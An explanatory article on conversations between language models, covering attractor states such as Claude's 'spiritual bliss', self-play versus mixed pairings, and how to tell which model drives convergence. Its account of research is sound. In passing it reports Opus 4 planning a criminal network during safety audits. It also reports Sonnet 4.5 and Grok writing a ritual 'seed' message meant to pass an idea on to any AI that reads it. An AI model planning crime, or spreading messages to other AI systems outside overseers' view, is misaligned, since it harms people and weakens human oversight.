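# Conversations between different language models as a test of which partner drives convergence

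## What is conversational convergence, and why pair different models?

When two language models talk to each other for many turns without a human, the exchange often settles into a narrow pattern. Researchers call this convergence, and they use the word both for two speakers becoming more alike over one conversation and for separate conversations ending alike after beginning differently. A theme, style or loop that conversations repeatedly settle into from different starting points is an attractor state, a term borrowed from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A conversation that ends on Buddhism is not evidence of an attractor if it also began there.

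Most of the evidence on attractor states comes from self-play, a conversation between two instances of the same model. Self-play can show that a model has an attractor state, but it is a poor way to find out what led the conversation there, so researchers also use mixed pairings, in which two different models talk.

### How two models hold a conversation

A chat model receives a transcript and writes the next message. The transcript usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions such as a role or a topic. After that, user messages (normally from a person) alternate with assistant messages (the model's own earlier replies).

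To connect two models, a researcher writes a short program that keeps two versions of the same conversation. The program sends an opening message to the first model and adds the reply to the second model's transcript as a user message. It then adds the second model's answer to the first transcript, also as a user message, and repeats the loop for a fixed number of turns. In each model's transcript, its own words have the assistant label and its partner's words have the user label. In the basic set-up, the models can influence each other only through this text.

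Experiments differ in how much the prompts prescribe. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics. Each debate opened with a neutral statement of the topic. The system prompts told one model to support the statement and the other to oppose it, and supplied reasons for each side. At the other extreme, researchers tell the models little more than that they can do as they like. The most famous attractor state appeared in open-ended conversations like these.

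### The "spiritual bliss" state

In May 2025, Claude's developer, Anthropic, described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document reporting the company's tests of the model. Anthropic connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, commonly with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic wrote that the state had emerged without intentional training for it.

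Word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each show how uniform the conversations were. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, "eternal" in 99.5% and "dance" in 99%. Emoji use varied more, with the most widespread emoji appearing in 65.5% of transcripts. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5%, although one conversation contained 2,725 of them.

In Anthropic's system card, the 90 to 100% figure is the share of conversations that turned to consciousness, which happened early. For the later spiritual stage, Anthropic wrote only "most". People often apply the figure to the later stage by mistake. The online post *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state* puts the share of conversations that reach bliss at about 100%, and Ko and Geiping put the full progression at upward of 90%. But Kyle Fish, one of the people who ran the experiments, has since made a stronger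 claim than the system card. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview he and Sam Bowman gave to the magazine Asterisk, he recalled that "basically all" of his conversations went from consciousness through gratitude to something like bliss.

An attractor should be reached from different starting points, so conversations that all begin with "do what you like" are weak evidence that the bliss state is one. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's automated safety tests, in which an auditor gave Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of those interactions still reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network and finished with fragments of Zen verse. Bowman gives a similar description in the interview. He says a prompt can steer the models elsewhere, but if they are simply told to discuss some subject, they reach a natural stopping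 point, begin to express gratitude, and go on from there.

The state also takes time to develop. When Anthropic let the two instances end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and gratitude but usually without reaching the spiritual stage. Their apparent tendency to end up in this state may therefore come partly from a program that keeps prompting them after they would have stopped.

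### The endpoint changed with the model

Eleven months later, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compared several generations of the company's models. The researchers ran 200 self-play conversations of 30 turns for each model, seeded with variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". They recorded the dominant topic and how each conversation ended. The results for three of the models, below, show how much both had changed.

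| Model | Most common topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32% of conversations) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Exchanges of single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations for Claude Sonnet 4 and fewer than 5% for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the conversation itself the topic half the time. The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation, compared with 37 for Mythos Preview and 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

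The 32% for Opus 4.1 and the "most" for Opus 4 measure different things, so they don't show that bliss had faded between the two models. The 2026 count includes only conversations that end in long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, while the 2025 wording covers themes. In the 2026 self-play test, which Anthropic ran on both models, consciousness was the most common topic for each, and both favoured the same cosmic set of emoji. An earlier comparison, in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* of August 2025, used simulated audits rather than self-play. Spiritual declarations were rare there, with no clear change from Opus 4. Newer models are harder to place because the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, all from May to September 2026, have no section on self-play.

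Still, all these models talked to copies of themselves under the same kind of prompt for the same number of turns, and their conversations ended differently. So the two-model format cannot by itself produce bliss, and the endpoint depends on the model. The comparison doesn't show which differences between the models matter. As Bowman pointed out in *Claude Finds God* about earlier versions, successive Claude models differ in their training data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it, so comparing them is very far from a controlled experiment.

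### A small bias that grows

The most widely discussed explanation comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He starts with a game in which someone asks ChatGPT to reproduce a picture exactly, then feeds the result back in with the same request, hundreds of times. Photographs of people end up as monstrous caricatures of black people. Alexander guesses that ChatGPT has a very slight bias towards adding diversity. The bias is almost invisible in any single picture, but it accumulates because each copy is made from the last one.

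Two Claudes in conversation form a similar loop. In what he calls "just a theory", Alexander suggests that Claude is "kind of a hippie", with a slight inclination towards consciousness and bliss, because Anthropic presumably trained it to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious. Someone who asks about flatworm genetics will never notice this inclination. But when two Claudes talk without an outside task, each message builds on the one before, and the inclination grows until nothing else is left.

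Bowman thinks the account is about right. Fish is less sure, and finds it surprising that this one dimension should dominate so overwhelmingly. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, raised a better objection. If each speaker picks up and exaggerates what the other just wrote, the conversation should become more and more manic, yet these conversations calm down and end in near silence. Fish agreed that they pass through distinct phases instead of continuing in one direction.

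The objection counts against the idea that a taste for ecstasy grows during the conversation, but it matters less if something else is growing. The post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that each turn might make the conversation simpler, more self-referential, more confident or harder to contradict. Silence fits growing simplicity, since it is about as simple as a message can get. Among the later Claude models, single-emoji exchanges also fit growing simplicity, and Mythos Preview's long discussions of its own failure to stop fit growing self-reference. Growing confidence seems a poor fit for a model that most often discusses its own uncertainty.

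Alexander's account leaves unclear whether the partner helps cause the drift, and this ambiguity matters more here. In the image game, one system drifts by working on its own output, without a partner. Yet people often retell the conversational version as a story about two speakers. Ko and Geiping, for example, describe each model as reflecting back a slightly intensified version of its partner's tendencies, which would make the partner a cause of the drift. The alternative is that each copy would have drifted to the same place whatever the other wrote, as long as nothing held it back. Both explanations predict the bliss transcripts equally well.

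### Why self-play cannot identify a driver

A toy calculation shows the problem. Suppose a single number measures how far each speaker has moved towards bliss, and both start at zero. The post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* proposes a model of this general kind, in which each speaker's next position depends on its current position and on the partner's last message. A simple version is:

new position = old position + d + c × (partner's position − own position)

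Here d is the model's own drift per round, and c is its susceptibility, the share of the gap to its partner that it closes each round. For simplicity, we assume both speakers move at the same time.

In self-play both speakers have the same d and the same c. They start together and move together, so the gap between them is always zero and c, which multiplies that gap, has no effect. With d = 1, the two copies go to 1, 2 and 3 whether they ignore each other completely (c = 0) or each close half of any gap (c = 0.5), so their positions can't show how much they influence each other.

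In real conversations between copies of one model, the speakers take turns and chance plays a part. If one copy happens to mention a turtle, turtles may fill the next ten messages. That would show that the copies respond to each other, but not that responding caused the long drift towards bliss. It also could not show that one model leads another, because there is only one model. If the copy that speaks first, or the copy with the "supporter" role, always introduces the theme, that would show an effect of speaking order or role.

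Opening messages give a little evidence about which partner drives convergence, because the first speaker has not yet read anything from the other. In a sample Anthropic published, Opus 4 greets its partner and immediately asks what kind of consciousness or experience it has. Mythos Preview most often opens by expressing curiosity about its own experience and asking the other instance not to give a rehearsed answer. At least part of the theme is therefore present before the partner has said anything, though this leaves open what happens over the next 29 turns.

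### What a different partner adds

If the partner instead never moves, the first model still goes to 1, 2 and 3 when c = 0. When c = 0.5, it goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and levels off at 2. The gap between the two models is no longer zero, so the first model's susceptibility, c, affects its path.

The same logic holds for real models, provided their self-play endpoints differ. Two models with the same endpoint would be nearly as uninformative as two copies of one model. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 would make a usable pair because Opus 4.1 often ends in capitalised affirmations and Opus 4.6 in single emoji, so a reader could tell which model's habits had prevailed. Such a pairing can help separate three explanations that self-play cannot distinguish: one model pulls the other, both give way, or both would have drifted the same way with any partner.

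Pairing different models also tests one possible cause of bliss. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* mentions that identical copies may confuse their identities, so that the boundary between the speakers dissolves. If that were the whole cause, bliss should vanish when the partner is recognisably a different model.

Ko and Geiping first ran each model against itself to see where it tends to end up, and found that the endpoints differ between models. Then they kept the debate format fixed and changed the partner. This design can't show where a model would have gone with no partner, because a model in self-play still has its own copy as a partner. The comparison only measures the effect of exchanging one partner for another.

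Researchers usually use embeddings to compare endpoints as different as a Sanskrit blessing and a policy argument. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and a separate program produces it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ko and Geiping turned every message into a list of 384 numbers and used the list for a model's last message as its endpoint, which lets researchers calculate the distance between two endpoints.

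## What would each explanation predict?

If two models' endpoints are closer together in a mixed pairing than in self-play, the models have become more alike. The distance doesn't show which model moved or whether the partner was the reason, so several explanations would fit.

One-sided pull means that one model draws the other towards its own usual endpoint and moves little itself. Under mutual accommodation, the models move towards each other, though not necessarily equally far. With a common tendency, both models would drift the same way with any partner, so they end up alike without influencing each other.

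A fourth possibility is that the pair reaches a state that neither model reaches in self-play. For example, one model might usually end in poetry and the other in policy proposals, but together they write each other farewell notes for ten turns. The farewell notes would then be a result of the pairing, even though neither model has drawn the other towards its own habits.

Ko and Geiping also list three ways two endpoints can move closer. Both models can move equally, one can move more than the other, or both can drift in a shared direction away from the line between their self-play endpoints. A new joint state would appear in their measurements as shared drift. They don't list a common tendency because they measure movement from the self-play endpoints, which already include whatever each model does with its own copy.

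In their pure forms, the explanations predict the following endpoints:

| Explanation | A with A | B with B | A with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided pull by A | A's usual endpoint | B's usual endpoint | Both near A's usual endpoint |
| Mutual accommodation | A's usual endpoint | B's usual endpoint | Both somewhere in between |
| Common tendency | A shared endpoint | The same shared endpoint | The same shared endpoint |
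| New joint state | A's usual endpoint | B's usual endpoint | A state absent from both kinds of self-play |

The last column is not enough on its own to show influence. Suppose two models begin with long, very different essays and finish by exchanging emoji. If each model also ends in emoji when it talks to its own copy, the two could have converged without either influencing the other.

Real conversations can also combine these explanations. Two models might share a tendency to write shorter messages as a conversation goes on, while one of them also takes up the other's favourite topic. So it makes more sense to ask which model drives each feature of the conversation than to look for a single overall leader.

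### An invented example

Suppose 90% of Model A's conversations with a copy of itself end in spiritual talk. Only 10% of Model B's do, and the rest of B's end in practical plans. (The models and figures are invented.) A shared tendency towards spiritual talk already looks unlikely, because B rarely ends up there with its own copy. What happens when A talks to B?

If 85% of the mixed runs end in spiritual talk, B has moved almost all the way to A's usual endpoint, as one-sided pull by A predicts. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone often produces a gap as large as the remaining five percentage points, so that gap doesn't show that A moved slightly toward B.

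If 12% of the conversations end in spiritual talk, B may have pulled A toward its own habits, but a researcher has to check how the other 88% end to find out. If most of them end in practical plans, B's habits have prevailed. If they end in farewell notes, which neither model writes in self-play, the pair has reached a new joint state.

A result of 50% looks like a compromise, and it is the easiest one to misread. To see why, score each model's last message from 0 (nothing spiritual) to 1 (nothing else). At least three patterns give an average of 0.5:

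| Pattern | A's last message | B's last message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 0.5 in every run | 0.5 in every run | 0.5 |
| Winner by run | 1 in half of the runs, 0 in the rest | The same as A's in each run | 0.5 |
| No influence | 1 in 90% of runs, 0 in the rest | 1 in 10% of runs, 0 in the rest | 0.5 |

Only the blend is a compromise in the ordinary sense. In the winner-by-run pattern, each conversation goes entirely to one side and the two models win equally often, so it would be wrong to report that the pair "meets in the middle". It would be more useful to find out what decides the winner, for instance whether the model that speaks first always wins.

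The distribution over runs separates these two patterns, because the blend gives a single peak at 0.5 and winner-by-run gives peaks at 0 and 1. But averaging the two speakers within each run can still hide a complete lack of influence. If A and B behave independently, only A ends in spiritual talk in 81% of runs and only B does in 1%. The average in each of these runs is 0.5, so 82% of all runs look like a blend. Scoring the speakers separately shows that A's messages are as spiritual as usual and B's are as practical as usual.

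Averaging embeddings can be misleading in the same way. The average of many endpoints can lie halfway between two models' usual endpoints even if no message is near that point.

### Which pairs can identify a driver?

A researcher learns little more from pairing two models with the same self-play endpoint than from pairing two copies of one model. If 90% of self-play runs end in spiritual talk for both A and B, and 90% of mixed runs do too, more runs would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help identify the cause. The pair might still be useful for studying another feature, such as style. If A's spiritual endings are full of emoji and B's are in plain verse, a researcher can see which style prevails in mixed runs, but not which model led the conversation to spirituality.

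If model B moves most of the way towards model A, A may attract every partner, or B may yield to every partner. Testing a single pair can't show which is true, even when the two models have very different endpoints, because both would produce the same movement.

Pairing A and B each with a third model, C, can help distinguish these explanations. If C also moves far towards A, while B hardly moves towards C, A's attraction is the better explanation. If B moves as far towards C as it did towards A, while C hardly moves towards A, B probably yields easily. If B hardly moves towards C and C hardly moves towards A, the effect may be specific to the pairing of A and B. A round robin, which pairs every model with every other, extends this comparison to a larger group.

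### The same problem in human conversation

People also adapt to the person they are talking to, and researchers were studying this long before chatbots existed. Communication accommodation theory, the main account of this behaviour, distinguishes convergence from divergence, in which speakers become less alike, and maintenance, in which they keep their usual style. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Giles, 2016) gives the example of someone who speaks at 100 words a minute and meets someone who speaks at 200. Speeding up to 200 is full convergence, and speeding up to 150 is partial. Symmetrical convergence corresponds roughly to mutual accommodation, and asymmetrical convergence to one-sided pull.

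Some of this research compares conversations within a group to conversations between groups, much as researchers now compare self-play with mixed pairings. Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe several such studies in *Communication, context, and consequence* (1991). In a study of female students, observers rated black students talking to each other as far more expressive than white students talking to each other. In mixed pairs, the black students became less expressive and the white students more so, so both groups accommodated. In a study of Japanese and American speakers, accommodation was closer to one-sided. The Japanese speakers used more small signals of attention, such as "mmhm", among themselves than the Americans did. When the two groups talked to each other, the Americans increased their use of these signals, while the Japanese speakers did not significantly change theirs.

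People can also overshoot. In conversations between men and women, both sides adjusted their number of long pauses so much that they went past each other. Overshooting can take both speakers outside their usual range of behaviour, so it is one way a new joint state can arise.

In pairs of unequal status, the higher-status speakers slowed down and the lower-status speakers sped up, so their speech rates diverged, though each believed they were converging. They were apparently adjusting to a stereotype of the other person. Changing someone's partner can therefore change their behaviour even if they aren't following what the partner actually does.

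#### Do the less powerful follow?

According to Giles, people often converge towards someone with more power, who doesn't return the adjustment. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Echoes of Power*, tested this idea on about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors and 50,000 exchanges between lawyers and Justices at the US Supreme Court. They looked at function words such as articles, prepositions and pronouns, which reveal more about style than about subject matter. For articles, their measure was:

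coordination = P(reply has an article, given that the previous message had one) − P(reply has an article)

If 60% of someone's replies contain an article, but 68% do when the previous message had one, the score is 8 percentage points. The person's usual rate is subtracted because someone who uses articles all the time would otherwise appear to be copying their partner. The measure has the same limitation that makes identical self-play endpoints uninformative. If one speaker uses an article in every message, the other's score is zero whatever they do, because there are no messages without an article for comparison.

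At the Supreme Court, lawyers coordinated more with Justices than Justices did with lawyers. The lawyers also coordinated more with Justices who later voted against them, and who therefore needed more persuading. On Wikipedia, editors coordinated more with administrators, who have extra powers such as blocking other users, than with everyone else.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues examined who gets followed separately from who follows. Wikipedia's administrators attracted more coordination than ordinary editors did but, contrary to the theory's prediction, they also coordinated more with others. This was because future administrators had already been unusually accommodating before their election. Compared with their own earlier behaviour, they coordinated less after promotion. Comparing two models directly carries the same risk of mistaking a lasting habit for an effect of the current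 partner.

Message length may explain the power effect. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, reanalysed the same two collections, accounting for the length of the message each person was answering. The effect disappeared on Wikipedia and reversed at the Supreme Court. They suspect the original finding arose because power and message length are correlated. A language model that writes longer messages than its partner could look like a leader for a similar reason.

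#### Leaders without followers

In *Natural Leaders*, Cohen Priva and Sanker (2020) tried to separate attraction from yielding. They used recorded telephone calls between strangers, in which the typical speaker talked to nine different partners. For six features, including pitch, speech rate and the choice between "uh" and "um", they asked whether some people converge more than others and whether some attract more convergence.

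They found consistent leaders, whose partners tended to converge towards them across calls and features, but no sign of consistent followers. So, at least in people, attraction and yielding are not simply opposite ends of one scale, and a study of models should measure both. Partners also had little influence. In the combined analysis, a speaker's habits in other calls had a weight of 0.71 in predicting how they spoke, compared with 0.05 for their partner's habits.

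For these weights, Cohen Priva and Sanker compared each speaker with a baseline of how the partner talked in other calls, because an exciting topic might make both people talk faster and at a higher pitch in the same call. The pair would then sound more alike even if they ignored each other's speech.

A prompt can affect two language models in the same way. *CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested all 64 pairings of eight open models, including each model with itself, and changed only the opening prompt. It scored the variety of the conversations from 0 to 1, with lower scores for repetition and for consecutive messages with similar meanings. Casual conversations averaged 0.25. The average fell to 0.16 when the prompt described solving a puzzle together and to 0.15 when it described a competitive negotiation. The prompt therefore has to stay the same when the partner changes. If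 a researcher compared casual self-play with a mixed pairing that had a puzzle to solve, they could mistake repetition caused by the puzzle for an effect of the new partner.

### Do models accommodate people?

*Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) applied these ideas to language models by having them take over one side of a human conversation. The conversations came from everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. A model read at least the first five turns, then wrote one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onwards. The other speaker's lines stayed unchanged.

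The study covered 16 models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Half had only their initial training on large amounts of text, and half were also trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared each reply with the previous message on length, use of function words, shared proper nouns and the share of words that were new. The score for length was 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the two lengths. A 10-word reply to a 30-word message scores 0.5, and two messages of equal length score 1.

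They also compared the model's reply with the line the human speaker had originally said at that point, and with a random line from the same collection. The random line shows how similar two messages would be merely because they come from the same kind of conversation.

Sixteen models and three collections give 48 combinations. The models' replies matched the previous message significantly better than a random line did in 39 of these for length, 41 for reused words, 44 for function words and all 48 for proper nouns. The replies were also significantly closer to the previous message than the original human lines were in 30 combinations for length and 38 for reused words. Instruction-trained models generally adapted less than the others, but they repeated more proper nouns.

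These are good reasons to think that models adapt to what they read. But the human lines were fixed, so only the model could adapt. The experiment could not have detected mutual accommodation, and it doesn't show which of two models would adapt more if both could.

#### Why adapting to context need not mean following a partner

A model's context includes its own side of the conversation as well as its partner's. Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first reply with all five earlier turns. On most measures, the reply was closer to the earlier lines of the speaker the model had replaced than to the other speaker's, so the models were adapting to the conversation partly by staying consistent with their own role. Human replies showed the same pattern.

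When two models talk, each model wrote the earlier lines on its own side. Adapting to those lines would help it keep its style and resist its partner's influence, but could also make it build on its own drift, as in Scott Alexander's image game. It's unclear how strong this effect would be, because Blevins and colleagues leave open whether models keep the two roles apart when there is no human speaker to imitate.

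A model can appear to adapt to its partner without responding to the context at all. The largest Llama model without instruction training used fewer quantifiers (words such as "some" and "many") than people did, whether or not the previous message contained one. Only 27% of the messages used for comparison had a quantifier, so a model that rarely uses quantifiers will usually match those messages. These matches count as adaptation even though the model's usual word choice produced them.

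Blevins and colleagues suspect that the real adaptation comes from the models' initial training. Models learn to continue whole documents, many by a single author, so continuing in the same style is usually a good prediction. This explanation doesn't require the human motives that Giles describes, winning approval and being understood. If they are right, a model may respond to the style of the preceding text rather than to anything about the partner who wrote it.

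Training as an assistant may create another habit that looks like following. In *Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics* (2025), Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale ran 90 conversations for each of two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with instructions to debate a claim, explain it or decide whether it was true. Gemini's pattern of convergence depended on the task, but even in debates, where people tend to stick to their own line of argument, it took up its partner's content early on. GPT-4o mini did so in all three tasks. Chaiyakul and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the models' role as assistants. An assistant that restates the user's point before answering would do so with almost any partner, including a copy of itself, so two such models could seem to accommodate each other when they only share the same habit.

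## What do public conversations between different models show?

People have been connecting chatbots to each other and publishing the transcripts since at least 2024. These show which model brought up a theme and how its partner answered, which an average over many runs can't show. But most are single conversations that someone shared because they were strange or funny, and in some well-known cases the prompt explains more of a model's behavior than its partner does.

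### The Infinite Backrooms

The most famous collection is the Infinite Backrooms, by the researcher Andy Ayrey. One Claude plays a computer's command line, and another Claude types commands to explore it. According to Know Your Meme, readers noticed in March 2024 that the Claudes seemed to converge on particular themes.

Ayrey's set-up pairs Claude with Claude, but a public replication lets users pick any two models. It includes ten logs from late 2024, four of which are between different models. Three pair Claude 3 Opus with OpenAI's o1-preview, and one pairs Opus with GPT-4o. The collection lacks the self-play logs needed to judge which partner drove any convergence in these four. It has no log of o1-preview talking to itself, and no self-play log uses the "science" prompt given to Opus and GPT-4o.

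The self-play logs are still useful because they show how much the command-line game contributes. In one log, which involves only two copies of GPT-4o, one copy opens a file on the imaginary computer and finds a welcome to the "hyperstition simulator" (a hyperstition is a fiction that comes true because people act on it). The other copy later invents a program that prints paradoxes, a table of mystical symbols and a cosmic garden sown with stars. But when two people ran GPT-4o with itself in ordinary open-ended chats, they mostly got bullet points, for example on how schools should consult stakeholders about AI. So if GPT-4o turns mystical in a command-line conversation with Claude, the game may be the reason.

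Sam Bowman found the backrooms style hard to reproduce. In the interview with Bowman and Fish, he describes the online transcripts as prophecies about the end of the world, styled like a computer terminal and not particularly blissful. He seeded his own experiments with instructions loosely based on the prompts he had seen and got "almost none of that", but the bliss state, which he hadn't asked for, "was just showing up everywhere". Bliss therefore seems to have been the stronger tendency in the models he tested. The online transcripts weren't necessarily flukes, though, since Bowman used newer models and didn't use the exact prompts.

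Human selection may also have shaped what people saw. Ayrey also runs Truth Terminal, in which a Llama model posts on social media. He told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he picks among branches of its output and steers towards novelty. It's unclear whether he did anything similar for the Backrooms. But even someone who doesn't intervene in the conversations can choose which ones to publish. If a pair of models does something remarkable in one run out of 20, a person who tries 20 runs has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and will probably share that run.

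### Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets Grok 4.1 Fast

In February 2026, an AI safety researcher published a more useful set of mixed conversations, covering six pairings, along with self-play results for a range of models. Each self-play conversation ran for 30 turns, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five openings, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want."

When two copies of the same model talked to each other, where the conversation ended up depended on the model. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures. Even when the researcher told them to talk about climbing, they ended up repeating a line about how climbing grades vary between gyms. Two copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into a word salad of physics and divinity, with phrases such as "GOD-QUARKBIGBANGS". A conversation between Grok and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might show which model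 shifts toward the other's habits.

The published excerpt begins with Sonnet welcoming the word "wave-mate", which seems to have come from Grok. Sonnet then promises to seek real insight over "performative depth" and to flag its uncertainties. It also asks Grok to describe a colour it has never seen, one that vibrates "at the frequency of mutual recognition". Grok names the colour "synchroil", from "sync" and "roil", and describes it as a shimmering pattern where their streams of text overlap.

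Each model's contribution can be explained without the other model. Grok's self-play also contains phrases like "fractal-echo-twin" and "sync whispers infinite", so synchroil is the kind of word it produces without Sonnet. Sonnet's interest in how two AIs relate to each other also appears when it talks to itself. In *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?*, an online post, two copies of Sonnet 4.5 spend their first messages discussing what it is like for language models to talk to each other.

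Several turns later, synchroil has become the centre of a ritual. Sonnet continues a "rite of encoding" and writes version 2.0 of a "seed", a message meant to pass the idea on to any AI that reads it. Grok affirms the transmission and writes its own version, in which readers vow to pursue "emergent truth over performance" and to "flag fractures". The vow closely follows Sonnet's earlier one and is the clearest case in the excerpt of one model taking up the other's words. The excerpt leaves out the start of the rite, so it doesn't show who proposed it.

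Sonnet has changed too. Its tentative vow has been replaced by capitalised headings and talk of an "attentional virus", which looks like Grok's influence. The evidence is mixed on whether Sonnet would have ended up somewhere similar with its own copy. Anthropic counted no bliss endings for this generation of Claude. But Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran five 60-message self-play conversations for each of seven models and found that Sonnet 4.5 reached spiritual or symbolic language in the first half and stayed there.

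The two studies used different prompts. Anthropic counted only one narrowly defined ending, while Lopez-Sola and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 itself sort stretches of conversation into six phases and counted the last two as bliss. Sonnet's ritual language is a departure that Grok might have caused by Anthropic's standard, but it may be close to normal by Lopez-Sola and colleagues' standard. They also found bliss in models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a spiritual turn in a mixed conversation doesn't have to come from Claude.

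Sonnet then tries to end the conversation. It writes that it must "break phase-lock with radical honesty", that the two of them are only iterating on their own outputs, and that ending now might be the best tribute to synchroil. Sonnet can evidently produce both the objection and the phase-locking metaphor without Grok, since one copy made the same move at message eight of the Sonnet 4.5 self-play conversation described above. That copy wrote "I felt us lock into phase" and proposed that they write a story together instead.

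Grok confirms the diagnosis, chooses "PATH B" and declares that "mythos served truth, now yields", all in the same ritual voice as before. The researcher's comment that Grok "doesn't care" doesn't fit this reply very well. A scorer would find that Grok followed Sonnet in the position it took but didn't change its style at all.

In the closing lines, Sonnet sends a wave emoji between two black squares and Grok sends the same message back. Sonnet then adds "Synchroil rests", and Grok repeats that too. Sonnet seems most likely to be driving the convergence here, because its conversations with its own copy also shrink to nothing. Its self-play conversation with the story ended in empty messages. In *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, Zhang (2026) started two copies of Sonnet 4.5 with "Hello there", and they said goodbye for dozens of exchanges. They could explain why they were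 stuck, but their messages still dwindled to thumbs-up emoji and "[No response]", which prompted another response. Grok's published self-play snippets, by contrast, are noisy.

The excerpt doesn't show who first sent the squares and the wave. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also repeated each other word for word, so exact repetition doesn't show that one model leads. This is also only one conversation, and in another run Grok might keep talking and Sonnet might keep answering.

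### Do mixed pairs repeat themselves less?

A reader of the February experiment compressed its files to try to measure how repetitive the conversations were. Compression programs store a repeated passage only once, so a conversation stuck in a loop shrinks more than a varied one. The table gives the original size divided by the compressed size for the six mixed pairs and for each model's self-play, which has two files for some models.

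| Mixed pair | Mixed file | First model's self-play | Second model's self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 | 3.2 | 12.5, 15.5 | 10.9, 11.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.3 | 12.5, 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.3 | 9.7, 11.3 | 12.5, 15.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8 | 11.1, 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 9.7, 11.3 | 10.9, 11.8 |
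| Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8 | 10.7 | 9.7, 11.3 |

The self-play ratios for all the models the reader tested range from about 9 to 57, except for one Llama file at 1.2. Other readers concluded that pairing different models produces richer conversations.

The gap between the mixed and self-play files looks too clean for that. The mixed files look like ordinary English text, which compresses by a factor of three or four. The self-play files have high compression ratios even where the conversations weren't obviously looping. The researcher found that Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less than the other models, yet its file has a ratio of 11.7. The ratio was still 10 when one copy of Grok played a human user and the conversation covered football, video games and recipes.

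The number of conversations in each file could explain much of the difference. The researcher used five openings for each model in self-play, so a self-play file may hold five conversations that share a lot of wording. The reader's table doesn't include the files' lengths or how many conversations they hold. Suppose one conversation takes up 100 kilobytes and compresses to 25, a ratio of 4. If a file holds five similar conversations, and each one after the first adds only 5 kilobytes when compressed, then 500 kilobytes compress to 45, a ratio of about 11, even though no single conversation is more repetitive.

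Differences between files other than the partner clearly matter too. Four self-play files are labeled with the same training checkpoint of Olmo, an open model, but their ratios are 17, 24, 43 and 54. This threefold spread is about as large as the gap between most mixed files and the corresponding self-play.

A fair comparison would need the same number of conversations of the same length in every file. Even then, a lower ratio wouldn't be evidence of influence. Two models with different vocabularies and recurring phrases will produce more varied text between them than two copies of either one, even if neither influences the other.

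### Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2

*Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* also includes a long conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The transcript starts at the first message, so a reader can trace where each theme came from.

A person wrote Kimi's first message, which introduces Kimi as another language model and says the two are free to discuss anything. Claude immediately asks whether Kimi has something like an internal experience, and wonders how consciousness might emerge, as one would expect from Sonnet 4, whose self-play often turned to consciousness. Kimi resists at first and says that it experiences nothing like consciousness, but it keeps the subject going by ending its message with a question to Claude about consciousness.

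After that, both models introduce new ideas. Claude remarks that having no memory between conversations is "almost Buddhist", and Kimi repeats the comparison in its next message. Kimi compares their insights to snowflakes that melt while you admire them, and Claude takes up the image. The humour seems to start with Kimi, which finds it "almost comical" that they understand themselves so little and later describes them both as cosmic jesters. Claude responds with "metaphysical comedy". By the end, both are describing a universe that laughs at itself, and each has said goodbye several times.

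The topic therefore more likely came from Claude and the comic tone from Kimi, which would mean that each model adapted to the other. However, nearly every message opens by praising something in the previous one and then extends it. If both models do this with every partner, the same escalation would happen with anyone, and the images they picked up would be partly a matter of chance.

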